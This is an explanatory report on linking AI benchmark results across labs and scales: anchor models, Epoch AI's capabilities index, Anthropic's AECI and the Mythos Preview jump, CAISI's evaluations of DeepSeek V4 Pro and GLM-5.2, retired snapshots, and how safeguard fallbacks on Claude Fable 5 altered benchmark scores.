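Any further shared models can be used to check the conversion. If Lab B places a third shared model at 16, the stretch and shift calculated above put it at 4 on Lab A's scale. If Lab A's own tests put it at 3, and random error cannot explain the gap, the labs' conditions differed or the formula is wrong for at least one of the models.

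### Models that fix the units and models that link the data

Unlike R in the example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the units of ECI, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. If Epoch AI picked two other models of different capability, every ECI value would change, but the models' ranking and their expected scores on every benchmark would stay the same.

Linking depends on models being tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If no model had been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, no choice of units would make the two groups comparable. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had surprisingly high or low estimated capabilities. The choice of units mattered less, since replacing WinoGrande with a different benchmark changed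 the estimates very little.

The two roles are easy to confuse because people use the word "anchor" for both. Epoch AI calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor models, and both help link benchmarks, as does any model with scores on several of them. But a lab can place its own results on the ECI scale by testing any two models with well-measured and sufficiently different ECI values, not necessarily these two. Suppose models with ECI values of 135 and 145 score 30% and 70% on the lab's private benchmark. The benchmark then has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.17, and a new model that scores 80% on it has an ECI of about 148.

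Epoch AI sets the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so neither has any uncertainty in the index. Their capabilities are still uncertain in the underlying data. The other models' intervals include that uncertainty because they describe positions relative to these two.

The exact version of a model used to set the scale's unit also matters. In the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI specified that the model at 150 was GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. It said there that it would try to keep the two values as it added benchmarks, though it has also said that it may revisit them.

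### Common-person linking

Educational testing has for decades linked two versions of an exam by including some of the same questions in both or by having some people take both. The second method, common-person linking, uses those people's results to align the two scales. It can be awkward with human test-takers, who get tired and may do better on the second version because they have practised on the first.

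Li and colleagues argue that language models suit this design well because they don't tire or improve with practice, and can answer every item. They used the design to analyse five benchmarks with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Fitting their statistical model to all of a benchmark's items at once would have taken too much computation, so they divided the items into subsets of at least 100. They split the 5,600 usable items in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, into 50 subsets and fitted the statistical model to each subset separately, using the answers of 3,467 language models. This produced 50 scales, each with its own zero point and unit.

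Every model had answered every item, so all 3,467 could serve as anchor models. Li and colleagues aligned the scales with the mean-sigma method, which matches the average and the spread:

s = spread on A's scale / spread on B's scale

t = average on A's scale − s × average on B's scale

With two shared models, these formulas give the same answer as the calculation above. With thousands of shared models, errors in the individual models' estimates mostly cancel out.

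Li and colleagues also found that item difficulties estimated from older models still worked for newer ones, but less well. They estimated the difficulties for ARC, a set of science questions, from 2,998 models released before May 2024. They then used short tests drawn from those items to predict the full scores of 322 later models. The average error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 when they split the models at random instead of by release date.

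Li and colleagues had far better conditions than an outsider comparing two labs, because they were joining parts of the same benchmark and had complete results from one leaderboard. Developers' published results are much less complete. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiles 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations.

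### Fixed-parameter calibration

Ability estimates also have to stay comparable as evaluators add new benchmarks. They can refit the scale to all the results each time, which educational testers call concurrent calibration. But the work grows with every addition, and each refit can shift the scale, so that last year's estimates are no longer comparable with this year's.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, April 2026) adapts another method from educational testing, fixed-parameter calibration. It links datasets through anchor items, whose difficulty and other parameters stay fixed once estimated. First, a pool of reference models answers all of one dataset. From their answers, the evaluator estimates every item's parameters and then chooses a small set of anchor items. To add a dataset, the evaluator estimates its item parameters while keeping those of the existing anchor items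 fixed, which places the new items on the existing scale. The evaluator then chooses anchor items from the new dataset too. To place a new model on the scale, an evaluator runs it on the anchor items alone and uses its estimated ability to predict its score on each full dataset.

The method needs reference models as well as anchor items. The models' answers to the old anchor items establish their ability. Their answers to the new items then show how hard those items are, just as R's two scores showed that benchmark Y was harder than benchmark X.

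Habba and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 428 models. They added the datasets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchor items per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as datasets were added. The following table gives the rank correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking from the full tests (1 means an identical order).

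| Collection | Items per dataset | Random sample | Concurrent calibration | Fixed-parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
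| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Fixing the parameters was almost as accurate as fitting everything again. The advantage over a plain random sample is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. With 100 items, the result on the leaderboard collection is 0.94, against 0.91 for a random sample, and there is no difference on MMLU. The 0.98 on MMLU is also less impressive than it looks, because some subjects, such as abstract algebra, have only 100 questions in total. Taking 100 items from each of the 57 subjects would use about 40% of the benchmark.

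All the results in the leaderboard collection came from a single leaderboard, so the error of 2 to 3 points shows how well scores on a few items predict scores on many under consistent conditions. Two labs that ran the same 100 anchor items with different prompts or answer limits could expect larger errors.

### What a link assumes

All the formulas that give each model a single capability number assume that one main ability explains most of the results. Under the Rasch model and ECI, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that two models with similar overall results can do well on different groups of questions.

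Ho and colleagues found such patterns in their own data. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Overall the formula still predicted scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

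Specialised models make poor anchors. Suppose benchmark Y is a coding test and R is unusually good at coding, so it scores 0.5 logits higher on Y than its general ability would predict. Y then looks easier than it is, and N's 60% on it leads to an ability estimate that is too low. Correcting for this would put N 1.75 logits above R instead of 1.25, and 0.37 logits above M.

Statistical models that estimate several abilities for each AI model can describe specialisation, and Habba and colleagues use one, but such models need a lot of data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports trying to fit two or three abilities to each of 14 smaller benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and CORE-Bench Hard. Most of the fits did not reach stable values, and none would have passed the checks that Epoch AI requires of its own, much simpler formula.

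Linking also assumes that the anchors stay the same. An anchor model must be the same snapshot with the same settings in both tests, and an anchor item must be equally difficult both times. Even a faithful translation might change an item's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) therefore ranks the items by difficulty in each language and uses the quarter whose ranks vary least as anchors. The researchers can then align English with each other language and look for items that have become easier or harder.

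Anchors should also score well away from zero and full marks, because scores near either end carry little information about ability. The standard error of the logit shows this for a 200-item benchmark:

| Score | Standard error (logits) | Effect of one more correct answer (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

If a model scores 100%, the logit of its score is infinite and the data put no upper limit on its ability. Real differences between models can disappear at scores well below 100%. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, cite scores of 91.3% for a Claude Opus model and 90.4% for a Qwen Plus model on GPQA, although the same two models were more than 20 points apart on the harder SuperGPQA.

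Epoch AI includes a model in ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues warn that when nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores provide little information about its difficulty, and the formula probably overestimates it.

In multiple-choice tests, the lower limit is the score from guessing. If benchmark Y had four options per question, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, and R's 30% would be barely better than that. If models guess whenever they don't know the answer, R knew about 7% of the answers and N about 47%, which puts N 2.5 logits above R, twice the original estimate. Li and colleagues include a guessing term in their formula for this reason.

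### When more anchors reduce the error

More anchor models make the estimated difference in difficulty between two benchmarks more precise. For M and N, the variance (the square of the standard error) has three parts:

variance of M's lead = variance from M's score + variance from N's score + variance from the link / number of anchor models

Only the last part shrinks as the labs add anchors. The table below gives the standard error of M's lead, assuming that every new anchor scores about the same as R. The right-hand column also assumes that anchors specialise, so each one's relative strength on the two benchmarks varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

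| Anchor models | Standard error without specialisation | Standard error with specialised anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Going from one anchor to ten halves the error when the anchors are specialised, but reduces it by only about a quarter when they aren't. Even an unlimited number of anchors could not establish whether M is better than N, because M and N have each answered only 200 items. The error from having so few items can be reduced only by testing M and N on more of them.

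Adding anchors does not help if they all share the same bias. If all ten came from a developer whose models are especially good at coding, and only benchmark Y tested coding, averaging them would give a precise but wrong estimate of Y's difficulty. A change in test conditions can cause the same problem if it affects the anchors and the new models differently. Suppose Lab B limits the length of responses, which lowers a new reasoning model's score but not the older anchors' scores. The new model will look weaker than it is, no matter how many older models the labs share. Anchors from several developers, with different strengths and ways of answering, protect better against these errors than many versions of one model.

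The anchors' abilities also matter, particularly when the new model is stronger than all of them. Suppose the labs share two anchors 10 ECI points apart, each with a linking error of 1 point. The link adds an error of about 0.7 points for a new model halfway between them, but about 4.3 points for a model 30 points above the midpoint, because the effect of a small error in the stretch grows with distance from the midpoint. If the anchors were 30 points apart, the error for that stronger model would be only about 1.6 points.

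Wang and colleagues face the same limit with anchor items. They calibrate their items on nine reference models, with 40 attempts per item, and keep an item only if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model much stronger or weaker than all nine would pass or fail almost every item, so Wang and colleagues generate new items near its level and use the same reference models to place them on the scale.

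Even a large set of anchor items can predict poorly if the items are badly chosen. When Habba and colleagues selected the items that best separated strong models from weak ones, the prediction error rose substantially because those items covered only a narrow part of the range. Grouping similar items and taking one from each group worked better. On the leaderboard collection, results were unstable with 25 reference models and reliable with about 100.

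Extra benchmarks can strengthen a link just as extra models can, provided they add new information. Lin and Lin ranked models using ten selected benchmarks and then using their whole collection, and checked both rankings against benchmarks they had set aside. For models with at least three scores among the ten, the larger collection raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. They also added copies of benchmarks already in the collection, which provided no new information. When all benchmarks had equal weight, the copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places.

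## What happened when private results were linked to public ones?

Anthropic tests its Claude models on many internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot run. In April 2026, Anthropic put these results on the same scale as public ones in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. To do this, it adapted the method behind Epoch AI's index, and it calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

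The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic fits the ECI formula to all the scores at once, so internal and public benchmarks share one scale of difficulty. A model can have scores on any subset of the benchmarks, but its margin of error is wider if it has only a few. Anthropic enters each configuration of a model separately, for example with and without written-out reasoning.

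Few models and evaluations connect the internal results to the public ones. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values, and it gave the index its own name to avoid confusion. The small overlap can distort comparisons between developers much more than comparisons among Claude models. If the few connecting models are unusually good at Anthropic's internal benchmarks, Claude models tested mainly on those benchmarks will get values that are too low relative to GPT or Gemini models.

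### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses AECI to track the pace of its own progress. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, so Anthropic looks for a doubling of that pace. It plots the AECI of each Claude model that beat all earlier ones, fits a line with one bend, and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it to get the slope ratio.

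Anthropic tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. An essay on the jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios, in AECI points per year:

| Position of the bend | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

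The higher ratio depends on very little data. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the steep part of the line covers two months and one new model. One extra point in Mythos Preview's score would add about 6 points a year to the slope and 0.4 to the ratio. Anthropic later gave that score a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8, wide enough to move the ratio by about 2.5.

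*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers from the ratio of 4.28 that Anthropic made 8.6 months' worth of progress in two months. A comment under the LessWrong version quotes figures from the Opus 4.7 system card that suggest a slightly smaller jump. A straight line through the earlier frontier models rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it, which is about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Anthropic made about seven months' progress in two.

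Anthropic tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable. It also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. Yet Anthropic concludes in the card that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. It is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which makes its score less precise.

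Anthropic calculates the 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals probably understate how much the values would change with a different set of benchmarks. If AECI were a simple average, its value would vary only half as much across these random samples as across entirely new sets of the full size. The method also can't detect a bias that all of Anthropic's benchmarks share.

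Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not caused the bend. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people behind the advances, which it took to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though external reviewers received more of them. It also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated an average productivity gain of about 4x from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that this gain less than doubles overall progress, because research also depends on computing power.

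### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can apply the same formula to public scores, as Epoch AI does, but without Anthropic's internal scores they can't recalculate AECI or find out how much of the jump comes from internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their AECI values.

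An outsider could try to convert AECI values into public ECI values using models that appear on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 on both, so the outsider would only need to estimate how much one scale is stretched relative to the other. According to the essay, the commentator Ramez Naam attempted a conversion with the help of a Claude Opus model and found a less impressive jump. The essay reports his analysis without verifying it and notes that his value for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one. Even a careful conversion would be limited by the few models and evaluations that connect Anthropic's data to Epoch AI's.

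Outsiders can also look for the same jump in independent data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. This supports the claim of a large jump in one field but can't confirm the size of the jump in general ability.

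### How a refit changes a model's score

Anthropic refits the whole index for each new report, so the same model can have different values in different system cards. The table shows the estimates from the cards for Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September), with 95% intervals and the number of benchmarks behind each estimate.

| Model | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
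| Mythos Preview | 158.91 (156.2–162.8) | | |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.3–165.4), 67 benchmarks | 161.3 (157.3–165.4), 67 benchmarks | 159.46 (156.3–165.5), 97 benchmarks |
| Opus 5 | | 162.1 (158.0–167.3), 40 benchmarks | 160.73 (157.4–167.1), 64 benchmarks |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 161.98 (158.2–169.0), 46 benchmarks |

Mythos 5's value fell by 1.8 points between June and September, and Opus 5's fell by 1.4 between July and September. Anthropic points out that such shifts are well within the error bars, but they are larger than some of the differences between models. A reader who compared Mythos 5.1's September value with Opus 5's July value would conclude that the newer model was slightly weaker, although it is 1.25 points stronger in the September fit.

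A model's value can change even when it has no new results. Epoch AI warns of this for the public index, because the index estimates all models and benchmarks jointly. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 sets the unit. If new data widened that gap by 5% on the underlying scale, a model at 161 would drop to 130 + 31/1.05, or 159.5, even if nothing else had changed.

A change of unit could explain only part of the drop in AECI. It would shrink every model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the same proportion, but Mythos 5's distance shrank by 5.8% and Opus 5's by 4.3%. Both models also had results on more benchmarks by September, and Anthropic's cards do not separate the two effects.

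Comparisons are safest between values from the same fit, and the July values for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may come from different ones. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 the same estimate, interval and number of benchmarks as in June, which suggests that it reused the June value instead of recalculating it. Either way, Anthropic described the two models as statistically indistinguishable.

The later cards suggest that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event rather than the start of a lasting acceleration. If progress had kept accelerating, the next frontier model should have been even further above the old trend, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. The June values imply a gain of 2.4 points in two months, or about 14 points a year, close to the old rate of 13.6. By September, Anthropic interpreted the jump as a single upward shift of the whole trend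 line. The intervals are several points wide, however, so three or four models can't rule out a moderate change in slope.

AECI can also miss progress in a single area. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress, but showed a big jump on a test of how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The blogger guesses that Anthropic had not given it the usual range of general skills. The September refit also changed Mythos 5's value by more than this 1.5-point lead.

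For the September card, Anthropic gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models on 212 benchmarks, and ten business days of access to the new model. METR used them for its own assessment of the model's research abilities. It did not set out to verify Anthropic's claims about specific thresholds.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also combined private and public benchmarks, but it ran the tests itself. In a May report, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

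CAISI fitted the Rasch model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Unlike AECI, which uses total scores, CAISI's method estimates the difficulty of each task. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. It controlled the scaffolds and token budgets for all tests. It ran V4 on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors in the setup.

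The results are on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. One logit is therefore about 174 points. CAISI gives these estimates with 95% intervals:

| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, with a margin of error of about 54 if the errors are independent, so those two may be equally able.

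To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind American models in time, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

### Where the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from

The two sides disagree mainly because they chose different benchmarks. CAISI says that it committed to its overall suite in advance instead of selecting benchmarks by their results. V4 and Opus 4.6 scored as follows on the nine benchmarks that CAISI reports:

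| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | +2 |
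| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |

V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but scored far lower on three other benchmarks. Two of those, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are the held-out sets in the suite. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, contains 285 difficult security challenges from a public platform. CAISI tested V4 on only some of these challenges and estimated the full score with its statistical model.

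The held-out results are consistent with the suspicion that V4's training fitted it too closely to public benchmarks. They could also mean that V4 is worse at abstract puzzles and long software tasks than at science and mathematics questions. CAISI's suite cannot fully separate these explanations, because the held-out benchmarks also test different skills from the public ones.

The published scores allow a rough calculation of how much the held-out sets affect the result, because in the Rasch model the weighted total score determines the ranking of models that take the same items. The calculation uses CAISI's equal weights for the five fields but ignores the older benchmarks that were also used to fit the model.

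| Benchmarks included | V4's deficit against Opus 4.6 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All nine | 7.7 |
| Without PortBench | 6.6 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 4.0 |
| Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 0.6 |

ARC-AGI-2 has the largest effect because it is the only benchmark for abstract reasoning and so gets a fifth of the total weight. PortBench shares the weight for software with SWE-bench Verified, so V4 would still trail clearly without PortBench. Converting these deficits into months would require GPT-5's scores on the same benchmarks.

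### Can anyone trust PortBench?

Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench's tasks or tests, so a flaw such as a faulty test or a choice of programming languages that favors some models could go unnoticed. An independent check would be particularly valuable because CAISI is a US government body comparing American models with Chinese ones. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help readers judge the design but not the individual scores.

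The reply is that developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, so a model's PortBench score is less likely to reflect memorised answers than its score on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. ARC-AGI-2 offers a partial check on CAISI's findings because another organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, created it and holds the tasks. However, those tasks are only "semi-private", which means that a limited number of third parties may have seen them, so they are less strictly protected than PortBench's.

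Later results show why a low PortBench score doesn't prove contamination. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 87.1% to 81.0%, but lost on PortBench, 60.7% to 78.0%. Both models are American, and their order still reversed. Contamination may have helped Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark, but GPT-5.5 may also be better at rewriting whole programs, which is a different task from fixing a known bug.

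### What changed in the GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI used the same statistical model in July to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis again covered 35 models, but this time it used 15 benchmarks. The published list no longer includes ARC-AGI-2 and now includes a new cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitBench. CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity.

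The July report discloses more about the method than the May report. It gives a standard error for nearly every benchmark score and names six older benchmarks that went into the fit but do not appear in the main results. It also explains that CAISI drew its trend lines by fitting straight lines only to models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1.

It also records details that could change a score. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. To check that neither the compression nor the setup had distorted the results, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on AIME 2026, another mathematics test, and on GPQA-Diamond.

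In other respects, the July report discloses less. The May evaluation listed four models' estimated abilities in a table, but the July report shows them only in charts. Neither publication includes the response matrix or the estimated task difficulties, so readers cannot refit the statistical model with different weights or without a particular benchmark. PortBench was still private in July.

Outsiders can repeat the public parts of the tests more easily for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 or GLM-5.2 and run the same version that CAISI ran. For Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI's July report used versions without the safeguards that the companies add around the model, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public versions have these safeguards, so outsiders may get different results.

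### Eight months or four?

Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about four months in May 2026, half of CAISI's figure for V4. But Epoch AI compares open-weight models from any country with the best models overall, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. They also use different benchmarks. Epoch AI's index combines its own tests with results from leaderboards and developers, whereas CAISI ran all the tests in its suite itself and gave a large weight to held-out tasks.

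Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so its index may understate how far those models lag. That would help explain the difference, but it doesn't show that eight months is the right figure. With only five equally weighted fields, CAISI's estimate depends heavily on which fields it includes.

Sampling error probably explains little of the gap between four and eight months. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 on CAISI's scale, the American frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. V4's margin of error is 28 points, which is less than a month of progress at that rate. The margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which could easily matter more.

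In CAISI's July results, the lag also varies by model and field. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. Part of the change since V4 may be real progress by Chinese developers, and part may come from the use of different benchmarks. V4 scored worst relative to Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which is not in CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2.

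## When does an anchor model stop being a fixed reference?

In the example of models M, N and R, M's lead of 0.13 logits over N depends on anchor model R performing equally well at both labs. Suppose ten of R's 200 answers on benchmark Y were marked wrong only because Lab B's hosting company cut them short, which lowered R's score from 35% to 30%. N was unaffected and scored 60%. Without the lost answers, R would be at −0.62 logits instead of −0.85, so N would be 1.02 logits above R instead of 1.25, and M's lead over N would be 0.36 logits instead of 0.13.

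Adding items to the benchmarks would shrink the random error in M's lead, about 0.31 logits, but not the 0.23-logit error from faulty hosting. The hosting fault biases the comparison between M and N because it affected R and N differently. If it had also lowered N's result by 0.23 logits, benchmark Y would have looked harder for both models, and the comparison would still have been correct.

An anchor model can fail because the service behind its name changes, for example through faulty hosting. It can also fail because its developer retires it, because safeguards alter its answers, or because it is too weak or too strong for the new test.

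### Retired snapshots

The two models that fix the units of ECI each have a service life of about 16 months. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5. The index can continue without them because Epoch AI sets their values by definition and their old scores still count. But outsiders can't run a retired model on a new benchmark, so other models have to link new benchmarks to the old ones. OpenAI set the same shutdown date for o3, the model with the disputed FrontierMath score.

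Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired, whereas an earlier version, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 61 days before it took effect in August 2026, exactly a year after the model's snapshot date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

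A model is sometimes still available after its developer retires it from its own service. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own retirement dates, which may be later. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Neither arrangement guarantees that an independent tester can use an old anchor model again at an affordable price.

Anthropic acknowledges that when a model is retired, researchers can no longer use it in comparative studies. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models with significant internal use from then on. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no comparable commitment.

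Preserved weights allow a developer to bring a model back, but they don't give outsiders access in the meantime. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, is an exception so far. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app, and others can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic does not promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

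### Changes behind the name

A model's name doesn't always identify a snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists "gpt-4-turbo-preview" as an alias that pointed to a dated snapshot, "gpt-4-0125-preview". If an evaluator records only the alias, a later reader has to find out which snapshot it pointed to on the day of the test.

Even when an evaluator has the right snapshot, the available settings can change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, so requests to that version fail if they include it. Earlier versions of the API still accept the setting for older models, but reject anything except the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. An evaluator who has tested at temperature zero therefore can't test a new Claude model in the same way. To keep the conditions equal, the evaluator would have to rerun the older anchors at the default temperature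 before they are retired.

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. An evaluator can keep a copy of the weights and use a hash to confirm years later that the file is unchanged. The model also can't have trained on items written after its release, so old open-weight models are useful for checking whether a new benchmark is harder or whether newer models have seen its questions.

The same weights can still produce different scores, as the comparison of GPQA-Diamond results across hosting companies showed. Number formats, batch sizes, response limits and chat templates (the formatting that separates instructions from answers) belong to the serving setup rather than the weights. Labs that share an open-weight anchor should therefore also share complete instructions for running it. Outsiders can rarely do this for a closed model.

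Open-weight anchors also tend to be weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about how far they lag, but both measure the lag in months. If every anchor were open-weight, the newest closed models would fall above the anchors' range, where small errors in how much one scale is stretched to match another have the greatest effect.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Safeguards can make one model name refer to two systems, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. Separate classifiers screen prompts to Fable 5 for sensitive topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a flagged prompt sent through the API was refused unless the evaluator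 had chosen to send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch.

Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which answered in about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. With those answers included, Fable 5 ranked first on its index with a score of 64.9. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and 22.0% when tasks involving Opus 4.8 were included. ARC Prize did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the private items for 30 days.

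Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, calculated scores both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA-Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes a score of 93.18% and confirms that the fallback affected GPQA, but it doesn't include the lower score, which comes only from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

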